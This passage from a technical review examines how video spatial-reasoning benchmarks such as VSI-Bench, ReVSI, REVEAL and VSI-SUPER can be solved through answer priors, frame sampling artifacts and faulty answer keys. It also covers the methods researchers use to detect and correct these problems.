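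On VSI-Bench's object-size questions, the random forest scored 61.4%, compared with 29.9% for the constant-answer baseline. Almost all of its predictive power came from one feature, the typical size of the object named in the question. People who watched the videos averaged about 50% across VSI-Bench's three types of measurement question, so a program without the video can apparently estimate sizes about as well as people.

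A model can estimate an object's size well without seeing the video if objects of that type vary little in size. In VSI-Bench, the longest side of a dishwasher averages 90.4 cm, with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm. A model that always answers 90 cm would get full marks for a 93.8 cm dishwasher, since the error is about 4%. Ceiling lights vary much more, averaging 71.8 cm with a standard deviation of 55.8 cm. If a light measures 127.6 cm, always answering 72 cm gives an error of about 44% and a score of 0.2.

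### Training on similar questions

Nobody should train a model on the test itself, but training on similar questions is common, and Brown and colleagues found that it teaches many of the same shortcuts. They generated 10,000 questions with VSI-Bench's rules, using different scenes from the same three collections of room scans. They trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a small open model, on these questions and tested it on VSI-Bench.

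With the video, its score rose from 36.7% to 57.1%, a gain of 20.4 points that put it above the 55.0% Cai lists for GPT-5. Without the video, its score rose from 25.9% to 44.7%, a gain of 18.8 points. The vision-blind gap therefore grew by only 1.6 points, so the higher score with video is weak evidence of a large improvement in spatial ability.

The blind model started about eight points below the constant-answer baseline, so learning the most common answer to each type of question could account for that much of its gain. The other eleven points or so probably came from more specific patterns, such as the usual size of a bed.

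Training raised the blind score almost as much as the score with video, so a higher score after this kind of training is weak evidence of better spatial ability. The model may still have learned to use the video better on some questions that it could also have guessed from the text.

Something similar happened on MindCube, a spatial benchmark that shows several still views of a scene. Cai reports that an open model trained on MindCube's own training questions scored 51.7% with the images and 50.7% without them, where chance is 33%, so the images contributed almost nothing. Cai's own model, SenseNova-SI, scored 85.6% with the images and 52.5% without them. Both models had learned in training to guess about equally well, and the scores without images are needed to measure how much SenseNova-SI gained from seeing them.

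### Removing questions that are easy to guess

Brown and colleagues use the bias scores to clean up a benchmark with a method they call iterative bias pruning. It repeats these steps:

1. Run the stress test on the current set of questions and calculate s(x) for each one.
2. Stop if every score is below a chosen threshold, or if the number of removed questions has reached a set limit.
3. Otherwise, remove a small batch of the questions with the highest scores and return to the first step.

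The scores have to be recalculated after each round of filtering because removing questions can create new patterns. Suppose 60 of 100 counting questions have the answer 2, 25 have the answer 3 and 15 have other answers. Removing 45 of the questions with the answer 2 leaves 55 questions. The most common answer is then 3, and always guessing it would be correct for 45% of them.

Brown and colleagues produced the published cleaned-up version, VSI-Bench-Debiased, in a pilot, filtering partly by hand and using a different approach for each type of question. They removed 2,768 questions, or 54% of the benchmark. This lowered the trained LLaVA-Video-7B's score from 44.7% to 32.0% without the video and from 57.1% to 48.7% with it, widening the gap from 12.4 to 16.7 points.

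The lower blind score is not surprising, because the filter targeted questions that are easy to answer blind. The smaller drop in the score with the video is more informative. Brown and colleagues also removed 54% of the questions at random in each of ten trials, and the gap between the two scores stayed at 12.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The filter's choice of questions therefore caused the change in the gap, not merely the smaller size of the benchmark.

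The effect was large for only some models. The table shows scores, in percent, for four of the seven models that Brown and colleagues tested.

| | Original: video | Original: blind | Debiased: video | Debiased: blind | Change in gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambrian-S | 66.1 | 46.9 | 58.3 | 32.3 | +6.8 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B, trained | 57.1 | 44.7 | 48.7 | 32.0 | +4.3 |
| InternVL3-9B | 43.6 | 32.5 | 41.5 | 28.2 | +2.2 |
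| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 35.9 | 27.0 | 29.6 | 21.2 | −0.5 |

The gaps widened the most for Cambrian-S and the trained LLaVA-Video-7B, which had both learned from large sets of spatial questions. InternVL3-9B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B are general models that had probably learned fewer of the benchmark's patterns, so removing those patterns made less difference.

#### What pruning changes and what it leaves

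Brown and colleagues acknowledge that pruning changed the mix of questions. They removed 86% of the medium-difficulty direction questions but only 2% of the easy ones, which offer just left and right, so the easy direction questions went from 4% of the benchmark to 9%. This makes scores on VSI-Bench-Debiased hard to compare with scores on the original. It doesn't explain the wider gap, because random removal at the same rate for each type left the gap at 12.4 points.

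Brown and colleagues note that shortcuts also remain in the debiased version. Training LLaVA-Video-7B on the 10,000 similar questions raised its score on that version by 17.4 points with the video and by 11.7 points without it. The gain without the video was about two thirds of the gain with it, compared with about nine tenths on the original version.

Automatic pruning was less effective than the partly manual pilot. When Brown and colleagues removed 54% of the questions automatically, the gap widened to between 14.1 and 14.7 points, about half the pilot's improvement or less. Removing the 1,000 highest-scoring questions without treating each question type separately didn't widen the gap.

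The choice of questions to remove also depends heavily on the program that calculates the bias scores. The language model picked 200 questions and the random forest picked 1,000, but only 68 were picked by both. Two random selections of those sizes would share about 39. Part of the difference may come from how each program ranks questions. Replacing the language model with another one also changed the ranking considerably, so no single pruned version can be treated as the correct one.

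Filtering can also leave a misleading pattern. Li and colleagues used a text-only model to flag guessable questions while building OVO-S-Bench. On the finished benchmark, GPT-5.4 without video scored 9.5% on questions about whether an object had changed, below the 25% expected by chance. They explain that the filter removed questions whose most plausible option was correct, so that option is wrong in many of the remaining questions. A model that learned to avoid the most plausible option could presumably do better than chance without the video.

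### Reading scores on the debiased version

Researchers now report scores on VSI-Bench-Debiased to show that their models don't depend on shortcuts. The model in *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026), which was trained for spatial tasks, scored 62.7% on the original VSI-Bench and 56.4% on the debiased version. The paper treats the drop of "only 6.3 points" as a sign of real spatial understanding. Cai makes a similar argument for SenseNova-SI, whose score dropped 5.9 points, compared with 8.0 for Cambrian-S-7B.

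Readers can infer little from the size of the drop alone. LLaVA-OneVision-7B's score also dropped 6.3 points, although its vision-blind gap hardly changed. Pruning can lower a score by removing shortcuts, removing questions that are easy for other reasons, or changing the mix of question types. Blind scores on both versions would help separate these explanations. To find out whether a model used the right part of the video, researchers have to black out or cut the relevant frames.

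### When the question is unnecessary

Text-only tests also fail to detect the shortcut that Xiao and colleagues described, where a model matches an option to the frames and ignores the question. In *Mitigating Easy Option Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Zhang, Li and Fernando (2025) gave models the picture or video and the answer options, but not the question. The models averaged 51.57% across six benchmarks, three of them with video, compared with 61.11% when the question was included.

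Even CLIP, a program that only measures how well a text matches an image, averaged 42.1% by choosing the closest match. A benchmark could therefore pass both a blind test and the stress test and still be easy to answer without understanding the question.

Zhang and colleagues rewrote the wrong options on NExT-QA, a video benchmark with five options per question, so that they also fit the clip. Without the question, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 62.31% to 25.58%, close to the 20% chance level. With the question, it fell from 79.56% to 50.36%, though the harder options may account for some of that drop.

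VSI-Bench is probably less vulnerable to this shortcut. Its options are usually directions, orders of appearance or objects from the same room, so knowing only what is in the video rarely rules any of them out.

### Balancing the answers from the start

Researchers can control the distribution of answers when they build a benchmark, instead of removing questions from a skewed one later. *ReVSI* (2026), a rebuilt version of VSI-Bench, does this for object sizes. It includes only 5% of armchairs between 75 and 95 cm, so a model that always gives the usual size will be wrong more often.

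Chapus, Crispim-Junior and colleagues (2026) did the same for counting in *CountVideoBench*. In each of nine video benchmarks that include counting questions, they found that the three most common answers covered between 45% and 93% of the videos. Their own benchmark has 2,600 computer-generated clips of cubes or spheres, with 100 clips for each of 26 counts between 5 and 50, so always giving the same answer would be right only 3.8% of the time.

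The best of 16 models gave the exact count in 27.6% of the clips. Because each count appeared in the same number of clips, Chapus and colleagues could also see that every model gave certain numbers disproportionately often. Accuracy peaked at those numbers and fell sharply at the counts next to them. Difficulty is unlikely to explain this, since 21 cubes are hardly harder to count than 20. The bias was weaker in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but still visible. On a benchmark where most correct answers happen to be the numbers a model gives most often, the same bias would look like an ability to count.

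## Changing the video and watching the answer

Suppose a model correctly answers that a clip of a dining room shows three chairs. Researchers can edit the clip to check whether the answer came from it. If they cut every frame with a chair in it, the answer should change to zero. If they play the clip twice in a row, the answer should stay at three, because the second showing adds no chairs.

A model has to pass both kinds of test. If it answered "three" for every dining room, it would pass when the clip repeats but fail when the chairs disappear. Removing the chairs would not expose a model that counts the same chairs again each time they appear, but playing the clip twice would, because the model would answer "six".

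### Cutting every frame with the object

*ReVSI*, the rebuilt version of VSI-Bench, takes 997 counting questions and cuts every video frame that shows the object in question, while keeping the other views of the room. The right answer is then always 0, and only an exact 0 counts as correct.

They also made two simpler versions of each clip. One repeats the first remaining frame, so the model gets a single view of the room, and the other is completely black. The table gives the percentage of questions that people and models answered with 0.

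| | Black | One view repeated | Object removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2 | 89.6 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.0 | 85.0 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 99.8 | 79.9 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 100.0 | 92.7 | 50.5 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 0.0 | 49.9 | 47.7 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 1.2 | 45.0 | 9.1 |
| SpaceR-7B | 14.6 | 24.3 | 8.1 |
| VLM3R-7B | 0.2 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Cambrian-S-7B | 0.0 | 2.8 | 1.1 |

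Even GPT-5.2 reported objects that were not there in about a quarter of the clips. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and the Qwen models all made fewer mistakes the less of the room they saw. The scores fit two explanations. A model that sees a dining table may expect chairs, or more views may contain more things it could mistake for a chair.

Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3.5-38B scored similarly on *ReVSI*'s counting questions with ordinary clips, at 46.9% and 43.8%. When the object was removed, Qwen3-VL answered 0 about half the time, while InternVL3.5 did so only 9% of the time. On black clips, InternVL3.5 consistently answered 2, the most common answer in VSI-Bench. *ReVSI* suggests that the model may have memorized what rooms usually contain, possibly because benchmark data got into its training.

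The last three models in the table were trained specifically on spatial questions, and the table also includes the models that two of them started from. SpaceR-7B, which started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scores 8.1% on clips without the object, down from 55.8%. VLM3R-7B, which started from LLaVA-Video-7B, scores 4.1%, down from 47.7%. Something in the spatial training made both models rarely answer 0, the correct answer for these clips.

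The training questions are a likely cause. No counting question in VSI-Bench has an answer below 2, and most specialized models were trained on questions generated in the same way. These models may have learned that 0 is never the answer. If so, their near-zero scores don't prove that they don't use the frames, since they might still be able to distinguish two chairs from four. A fairer test would be to remove two of four chairs, so that the right answer is 2.

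Cambrian-S-7B's results on intact clips give little reason to think it would pass. It scored 48.4% on the ordinary counting questions, less than the 52.2% it would have scored by always giving the most common answer.

### Questions about a black screen

*ReVSI* also asked four models for the size of objects in completely black clips. The prompt told them to answer from visual evidence. InternVL3.5-38B scored 48.6% on the black clips, compared with 70.2% on the real ones. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 0.3% on the black clips and 68.6% on the real ones.

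Giving the same size for every object scores only 17.4% on these questions, so InternVL3.5-38B must have used the typical size of each kind of object. Its score also shows that the questions are still easy to guess, even though *ReVSI* deliberately includes many objects of unusual size.

Qwen3-VL-32B's near-zero score means that the model doesn't offer a plausible size when it can see nothing, which is good behavior. The score is weaker evidence that the model measures objects when it can see them. A model could get the same two scores by giving the usual length of a sofa whenever the clip shows one.

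Whether a model recognizes that a video shows nothing also depends on the question. Sethuraman and colleagues included black clips in REVEAL and asked for the first action, the last action or the order of actions in a cooking video. Qwen2.5-VL-7B handled only 15.6% of these questions correctly, although it answered 0 for 99.8% of the black clips in *ReVSI*. Zero is a natural answer to a counting question, but "What is the first action?" presupposes that something happens, so asking it about a black clip partly tests how a model handles a false premise.

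Gemini 2.5 Pro did even worse, at 8.5%. On questions about first and last actions, its score fell from 9.3% with 10 seconds of black frames to 1.0% with 45 seconds. Sethuraman and colleagues speculate that more empty frames make the model rely more on the wording of the question.

### Clips in the wrong order

The earlier shuffling experiments kept the original answer key, so a steady score could simply mean that the questions did not depend on order. REVEAL avoids this problem by changing the answer key to match the reordered clip. Sethuraman and colleagues cut cooking videos into separate actions and rearranged them, so that someone might serve a dish before cooking it.

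People scored 94.9% on the rearranged clips and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69.1%, so it usually answered from what the video showed. GPT-5-nano scored 24.5% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 16.0%. Between 55% and 68% of the models' wrong answers were the ones a normal recipe would suggest.

That share is nearly the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro (66.9%) and Qwen2.5-VL-72B (68.3%), but Gemini made far fewer errors. If the shares hold for the rearranged clips alone, Gemini gave the usual order for about 21% of the questions and Qwen for about 57%.

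#### Reversed clips and "spatial" anomalies

In another part of REVEAL, models have to find what is wrong with an altered clip. People found 97% of the "temporal" anomalies and 93% of the "spatial" ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 30.6% and 91.3%, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B found 2.8% and 56.2%.

The "spatial" anomalies are a color tint, visual noise, or a picture of a car, bus or airplane pasted onto the frames. A viewer can notice each one in a single frame. None of them involves distance, direction or layout, so the word "spatial" is misleading here, and Gemini's 91.3% is not evidence of the abilities that VSI-Bench tests.

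Detecting most of the temporal anomalies requires comparing frames. Sethuraman and colleagues played clips backwards, shuffled five seconds of frames, cut out eight to ten seconds, or mixed in another video. In one reversed clip, water rises out of a cup and back into a beaker. Neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor GPT-5-nano reported anything odd.

The low temporal scores are more striking because the test was lenient in some ways. One of the three prompts for each clip named the kind of problem to look for, such as reverse motion, and the grading model accepted a partial mention of the anomaly. The high scores for tints and noise are harder to interpret, because they cover only altered clips and don't show how often a model would report a tint in a normal one. A tendency to agree with the prompt can't explain the whole pattern, though, since the prompts about time were just as suggestive and most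 models still missed the anomalies.

Models also fill in events that have been cut from a video. Sethuraman and colleagues removed one step from a sequence of actions in each of 100 clips and asked for a summary of what remained. Gemini 2.5 Pro accurately summarized 38% of the clips, compared with 78% for people. The gap was much smaller when the task was to choose the right sequence from a list, with Gemini at 70% and people at 82%.

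### Videos in strips

REVEAL's striped clips are meant to leave the answer unchanged. Sethuraman and colleagues copied each frame four times and covered three quarters of every copy with black vertical strips. Each copy shows a different quarter, so the four together show the whole picture. The clip plays at 96 frames per second instead of 24, so all four copies pass in about 42 milliseconds. Human vision blends images over a longer period than that, so people see a nearly complete picture.

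On questions about time and sequence, people scored 95% with the original clips and 92% with the striped ones. The table gives the scores of four models on the same questions.

| | Frames received | Original (%) | Striped (%) | Striped, with "cannot answer" as an option (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 per second | 80 | 40 | 8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 75 per clip | 51 | 31 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 per clip | 44 | 6 | 6 |
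| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 64 per clip | 43 | 2 | 3 |

Sethuraman and colleagues conclude that models cannot combine partial evidence over time. But frame sampling could explain much of the drop, because the models did not receive what the people saw.

Gemini 2.5 Pro received 24 of the clip's 96 frames per second, or one in four. The strips also repeat every four frames, so if the sampled frames were evenly spaced, they all showed the same quarter of the picture and the other three quarters were always black.

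The open models received 64 frames per clip. A 30-second clip has 2,880 striped frames, so the models would get one in every 45, nearly half a second apart. Those frames include all four sets of strips, but from different moments, so the strips would still fit together for a wall but not for a running child.

Gemini's answers are consistent with this explanation. Its score fell from 40% to 8% when it was allowed to reply that it could not answer, which is a reasonable reply from a model shown a quarter of the picture.

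Another reason to doubt the open models' scores of 2% and 6% is that guessing should be right about 20% of the time on these questions, which come from NExT-QA. Such low scores suggest that the models often did not choose any of the options. If so, the scores are weak evidence of whether the models can combine frames.

People's scores also depend on the pattern. In a check with 25 clips per setting, people scored between 80% and 100% with vertical strips but only 20% with horizontal ones. Their high scores reflect both how the eye blends flickering images and how well they understand video.

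Because sampling could be a problem, Sethuraman and colleagues devised a cleaner test. They cut a still picture into quarters and showed one quarter per frame. They chose pictures that can't be identified from any single quarter, such as one with a word running through the middle. People scored 84 out of 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40, and the three open models scored between 2 and 6.

Sampling is a much weaker explanation for the failures when a clip has only four different frames. The results do not include scores for the uncut pictures, so some failures may come from trouble with reading or object recognition. These 2025 models still probably had real trouble joining parts of a picture across frames, though the striped clips probably exaggerate it.

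### The dispute over Cambrian-S

In November 2025, researchers released Cambrian-S, a family of open models trained on spatial questions, together with a benchmark called VSI-SUPER. Several of them had also worked on VSI-Bench. They wanted to test "spatial supersensing", which roughly means building up a picture of the surroundings from a continuous stream of video and using it to predict what comes next. VSI-SUPER has two tasks:

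- In the recall task, an editor has inserted the same object, such as a teddy bear, into four frames of a long video. The bear might appear on a bed, in a bathtub, in a sink and on the floor. The model has to choose the correct order of these places from four options. The videos last from ten minutes to four hours.
- In the counting task, the video joins clips of many different rooms, and the model has to say how many different chairs, for example, appear in all of them together.

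Within weeks, Udandarao, Karthik and colleagues (2025) challenged both tasks in *Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing*. They solved the recall task with a very simple program and edited the counting videos in a way that should not have changed the answer.

#### Solving recall with four frames

The program, called NoSense, has no language model and no representation of space. It uses SigLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, as CLIP does. NoSense works as follows:

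1. Take one frame per second and compare each with the name of the object, such as "teddy bear".
2. Keep the four frames that match best, in the order in which they appeared.
3. Compare each of the four with text that combines the object and each place, such as a teddy bear and a bathtub.
4. For each answer option, add up how well the frames match the places in that order, and choose the option with the highest total.

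If r(1, bed) is the match between the earliest of the four frames and the bed, the option "bed, bathtub, sink, floor" gets the score

r(1, bed) + r(2, bathtub) + r(3, sink) + r(4, floor).

NoSense correctly answered 98.3% of the questions about ten-minute videos, 96.7% of those about one-hour videos, and about 95% of those about four-hour videos. Cambrian-S scored 45.0% on the ten-minute videos and 40.0% on the one-hour videos. When Udandarao and colleagues gave NoSense the whole question instead of just the object's name, it still scored 75.0% on the one-hour videos.

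A program that does not model layout or movement can therefore solve the recall task almost perfectly. Udandarao and colleagues suggest that much of Cambrian-S's score comes from the same kind of frame matching, because it also searches its stored frames for the best matches to the question. That is plausible, but they did not test it by altering the recall videos. If Cambrian-S does use this shortcut, it does so poorly, since its score is less than half of NoSense's.

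#### Playing the counting video again

To count objects in a long video, Cambrian-S predicts what the next frame will look like and treats a large error as a surprise, which usually means that the camera has entered a new room. At each surprise, it counts the objects seen since the previous surprise and clears its memory. At the end, it adds up the counts. This works only if the camera never returns to a room.

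Udandarao and colleagues tested that assumption by playing each ten-minute video several times in a row. Repeating a video doesn't change the number of different objects in it, so the answer should stay the same. But the method's mean relative accuracy (MRA) fell from 42.0% to 3.6% with two repeats and to 0% with five, and its counts grew almost in proportion to the number of showings. The added length did not cause the drop, because the score held up much better on ordinary VSI-SUPER videos that were just as long.

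The growing counts are better evidence than the score of zero. MRA gives no credit to any answer that is off by 50% or more, so a model that counted correctly would score zero if one repeat of the video doubled its count. A model that undercounts can even score higher after the repeat. If a video has 20 chairs and the model finds 12, its error is 40% and it scores 0.2. If playing the video twice doubles its count to 24, the error falls to 20% and the score rises to 0.6.

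Cambrian-S fails on the repeated videos because it adds up counts from separate stretches of video, so it counts a chair again whenever the chair reappears, however well it recognizes chairs. The repeated videos show a flaw in how it combines counts, but they don't show what it perceives within a single room. They also show that its 42.0% score depended on the video never returning to a room, so the score was poor evidence that it kept track of individual objects.

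#### The reply from the Cambrian-S team

Udandarao and colleagues sent their findings to the Cambrian-S team before publishing, and printed the team's reply of November 20, 2025 in an appendix. The team called the experiments sound and encouraged publication.

The group conceded the point about counting. They already knew that repeated scenes were a limitation of their method, and had left them out because such scenes make a strong, general solution much harder to find. They agreed that the next version of the counting task should probably include repeated scenes, and said they were collecting real long videos to replace joined clips.

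The team disagreed with the criticism of the recall task. It compared the task to "needle in a haystack" tests for language models, which hide a fact in a long document and ask the model to find it. A search function can find the fact at once, but the test is still useful because it measures how well a language model handles long text. Similarly, the recall task is meant for general models with long memories, not for tools that can only find hidden items.

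The team added that it had assumed a model would not know the question while watching. People notice and remember things before anyone asks about them. NoSense needs the object's name from the start because it uses the name to select which four frames to keep. The team admitted that it had not explained this condition clearly and promised to do so.

The condition is reasonable, but it does not make the recall task a good test of spatial understanding. NoSense could satisfy it by storing SigLIP's numerical summary of every frame and searching the summaries once the question arrives. It would find the same four frames and give the same answers. A four-hour video at one frame per second would need 14,400 summaries, which take up about 29 megabytes if each consists of 1,000 two-byte numbers. Knowing the question in advance therefore saves memory but does not affect accuracy.

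The comparison with a haystack is stronger, but it grants that the recall task measures whether a model can find something in a long input. A low score is therefore still informative, because it means a general model failed to find or remember four odd pictures. But a high score would not show that the model understood the layout of a home, and Udandarao and colleagues are right that the term "supersensing" implies this understanding.

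### Later tests with real footage

Two studies from 2026 address these criticisms with more realistic videos. In *Towards Spatial Supersensing in the Wild*, Gu, Xin and colleagues (2026) object that VSI-SUPER consists of random short clips, mostly from homes, joined together with artificial objects added. Their benchmark has 442 unedited videos of streets, shops, stations and other places, the longest over four hours. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.4%, GPT-5.4 34.5% and Cambrian-S-7B 34.2%.

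In one of their tests, the model has to put four pictures of places in the video in order. The altered version shows the same places with the camera facing another way, which should not affect the order. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 26.0% to 24.9%, and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 25.7% to 24.4%. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that models lose track of a place when the view changes. But with four answer options, guessing is right 25% of the time, so these models had shown no ability to order the places even before the view changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 63.8% with the altered views, so a model can do the task.

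Changing the question was more revealing. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 50.2% of the time when asked for the order in which objects first appeared, but 30.5% of the time, not far above chance, when asked for the order in which they were last visible. It may often answer both questions with the order of first appearance. Models received only 128 frames per video, about one every 18 seconds on average, so they probably missed some appearances, but that should affect both questions about equally.

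In *PlaceTally*, Osmanli and Gong (2026) tested counting when the camera actually returns to a room. They joined separate recordings of real rooms into videos of about 11 minutes. Each return visit is a new recording, often from another side of the room, and every question is about a type of object that appears on more than one visit.

Cambrian-S-7B scored 2.1% with its surprise-based method and 34.1% when it processed the whole video at once. The best baseline without video scored 41.6%. With the surprise-based method, the model's typical answer was 8.6 times the true count. The videos average 8.2 visits to 5.7 rooms, so counting objects again on each return visit would inflate the totals by less than half if objects were spread evenly. Most of the excess must come from something else, probably surprises in the middle of a room that split one visit into several.

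Osmanli and Gong also found that answers in the original counting task can be estimated from video length, a problem separate from return visits. Their baseline used only the length of a VSI-SUPER video and the number of objects of each type expected for that length. It scored 80.8% on the one-hour videos, because longer videos contain more rooms and so more chairs. On Osmanli and Gong's own one-hour videos, a baseline that relied on length scored 17.5%.

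Their system, PlaceTally, meets the Cambrian-S team's condition because it organizes the video before it receives the question. It cuts the video into fragments and classifies each as showing a new place or one that appeared earlier. When a question arrives, a language model counts the objects in each place once, and the system adds up the results. PlaceTally scored 62.5%, while the same language model scored 51.2% when given the whole video. On recordings from a different kind of camera, PlaceTally recognized places less reliably and did worse than the whole-video method.

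To see whether return visits affected the answers, Osmanli and Gong cut them out of 60 videos. Returns add no new objects, so a good system should score about the same with and without them. PlaceTally scored 61.9% with all the returns and 64.4% with none.

Whole-video reading was just as steady, at 51.4% and 52.3%, but its answers changed too little when they should have changed. On the full set of test questions, 87% of its answers were 1, 2 or 3, and they rose by an average of only 0.32 for each additional object in the video. PlaceTally's answers rose by 0.72, and a perfect counter's would rise by 1.

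## Errors in the tests themselves

The scores so far are valid only if the answer key is right and the frames a model receives contain the answer. On spatial benchmarks, both conditions often fail. *Validity Pitfalls in VSI-Bench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the project page for *ReVSI*, describes a VSI-Bench video that shows a space of 40 square metres with 27 chairs, while the key lists 24.9 square metres and 23 chairs. A model that correctly answers 40 square metres is 61% away from the key, so its mean relative accuracy (MRA) is 0. A correct count of 27 chairs scores 0.7.

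### Answer keys made from 3D scans

The objects in VSI-Bench's 3D scans were labeled for research on such scans, and the annotators worked from the reconstructed surfaces instead of the videos. Scans often have holes, so the labels can miss a chair that is plainly visible in the video or cut off part of a door. In the space with the 27 chairs, the answer key gives the door's longest side as 151 cm, but it is more than 195 cm. Room areas were calculated by an algorithm that outlines the scanned points, which can make a room too small where the scan is incomplete.

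The *ReVSI* team checked every VSI-Bench question about counts, object sizes and room sizes by hand. They found that 27% of the 565 counting questions had a wrong answer and 11% were ambiguous, according to a summary of *ReVSI* on the website Paper Notes. Questions about shoes are ambiguous, for example, presumably because a pair could count as one or two.

The 27% figure is hard to reconcile with people's scores. Yang and colleagues, who built VSI-Bench, describe repeated rounds of human review. People scored at least 94% on a sample of 50 counting questions. If 27% of the answers in the key were wrong, people who counted perfectly would have to average 0.78 on the faulty questions to reach that score (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.78 ≈ 0.94). That is unlikely, because most counts are small, and a correct answer of three scores 0 when the key lists two. The sample may have had fewer errors than the full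 set, or 27% may be too high.

To repair the benchmark, the *ReVSI* team relabeled 381 scenes from five collections of scans, comparing each scan with its video. They corrected the boxes around objects, added objects missing from the old labels, and drew room outlines by hand. The new labels cover 5,365 objects, up from 3,185. They also left out rooms without clear boundaries.

The wording of some questions also needed repair. VSI-Bench has questions about how many chairs are "in this room", but many videos show several connected rooms, and the answer key often gives the total for all of them. A model that correctly counted the chairs in one room could therefore lose points. The new version uses "the scene" instead.

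### Questions that the frames cannot answer

An answer key that is correct for the full video can be wrong for the frames a model receives. In one video with three suitcases, 32 evenly spaced frames show two of them and 16 show only one. A model given 16 frames scores 0 for answering one, which matches what those frames show, while a guess of two scores 0.4.

*ReVSI* measures how often this happens by checking which objects appear in the sampled frames. The table gives the percentage of VSI-Bench questions that can be answered from the frames and whose original answer is still right. The last row is calculated from the published counts.

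| Question type | 16 frames | 32 frames | 64 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object size | 86 | 96 | 98 |
| Object count | 77 | 88 | 94 |
| Absolute distance | 77 | 92 | 97 |
| Relative direction | 70 | 90 | 96 |
| Relative distance | 54 | 80 | 92 |
| Appearance order | 28 | 48 | 70 |
| All six types | 67 | 84 | 92 |

These figures assume that the key is right for the whole video, so the real shares are lower.

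Appearance-order questions do worst because the sampled frames must show all four objects, and each must first appear in a different frame. If the sofa and the suitcase first appear in the same sampled frame, a model can't tell from the frames which came first. With 16 frames, a model that used its input perfectly would get 28% of these questions right, or about 44% if it guessed among the four options whenever the frames did not show the order.

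*ReVSI* addresses this with separate questions and answers for 16, 32, 64 and all frames of a video. For one video, the correct number of chairs is 6, 9, 11 or 12, depending on how many frames are used. An object counts as visible if it fills more than 5% of at least one frame, and a person decides the other cases. The 16-frame version leaves out questions about room sizes and routes, because so few frames rarely show them in full. The team recommends at least 64 frames for videos of single rooms.

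The Video Thinking Test has a simpler rule that 80 frames must be enough to find the answer, and it gives every model 80 frames. This works well for clips of about a minute, but only if the model receives at least that many frames. If someone runs the same questions with 16 frames, some may ask about things the model was never shown.

More frames still help when the expected answers match the frames the model is given. On questions about absolute distance, the open model Qwen3-VL-32B scored 49.1% with 16 frames, 58.3% with 32 and 65.0% with 64, although the questions differ somewhat between the versions. Closely spaced frames overlap more, which presumably makes it easier to work out how the camera moved.

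Yang and colleagues disagree that the correct answers should depend on the frames a model is given. They tested their model, Cambrian-P, only against the answers for the full video. They argue that a benchmark should measure whether a model answers correctly about the video, however its input is set up. They also had a practical problem, because Cambrian-P uses 128 frames and *ReVSI* has no answers for that number.

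Their position makes sense for judging a finished assistant, since someone who uploads a video of three suitcases wants to hear "three". But if the assistant says "one", the only way to tell whether it miscounted or was never shown the other two is to compare its answer with the number visible in the frames it received.

### How the scores moved

On counting, the corrected benchmark reversed the order of two leading models. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 45.3% on VSI-Bench to 60.1% on *ReVSI*, and Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 74.0% to 46.9%. Averaged over the seven question types that both benchmarks share, Gemini rose from 57.2% to 60.9% and Qwen fell from 61.8% to 53.3%. (The published VSI-Bench average for Gemini is 60.5%, which doesn't match its seven scores and seems to include an eighth type.)

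*ReVSI* changed the questions as well as correcting the labels, so any difference in scores may not be due to the corrected labels alone. It added questions about the total of two kinds of object rather than one, the farthest object rather than the closest, and directions when the person faces away from an object rather than towards it. The table separates the old forms from the new ones.

| | VSI-Bench (%) | *ReVSI*, old form (%) | *ReVSI*, new form (%) |
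|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, object count | 45.3 | 58.3 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, object count | 74.0 | 62.4 | 31.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, relative distance | 70.0 | 73.0 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, relative distance | 55.6 | 68.2 | 39.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, relative direction | 60.8 | 55.7 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, relative direction | 59.1 | 50.0 | 17.9 |

Qwen3-VL-32B is still ahead of Gemini 3 Pro on the old form of counting question, so the reversal depends on the questions that ask for a combined total, which have little to do with faulty scans. Scores on the old form are also not fully comparable between the two benchmarks, because *ReVSI* brought back objects that occur only once, which VSI-Bench excludes.

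Qwen3-VL-32B scored 17.9% on the new direction questions in which the person faces away from the object, below the chance rate of at least 25%. Turning around swaps left with right and front with back, so the most likely explanation is that the model often answers as if the person were still facing the object.

Gemini's rise is also less certain than it looks, because *ReVSI* tested proprietary models on small samples to save money. It used 1,093 *ReVSI* questions and the official VSI-Bench sample, which has only 50 questions of each type. A score based on 50 questions can easily be off by ten points. Gemini 3 Flash rose by 20 points on counting, but GPT-5.2 hardly changed (57.1% to 56.2%).

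*ReVSI* concludes that proprietary models consistently beat open ones on numerical questions once the answer key is corrected. That holds for counting and object size, but on absolute distance the open Qwen3-VL-32B scored 65.0% and the proprietary Gemini 3 Pro scored 54.7%. The safer conclusion is that VSI-Bench's ranking of these models was unreliable. Models trained on spatial questions can lose more points than general ones between the two tests. The model in *Annotations as Rollouts* (2026) scored 14.9 points lower on *ReVSI* than on VSI-Bench, while the model it started from scored 6.3 points lower.

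### Why longer distances earn higher scores

Most models scored higher on absolute distance in *ReVSI* than in VSI-Bench, although its distances are longer and should be harder to judge. The scoring explains much of this. Because MRA uses relative error, the same mistake costs less when the objects are farther apart. An answer that is half a metre too long earns:

- 0 if the true distance is 0.9 metres (an error of 56%)
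- 0.7 if it is 3 metres (17%)
- 0.9 if it is 6 metres (8%)

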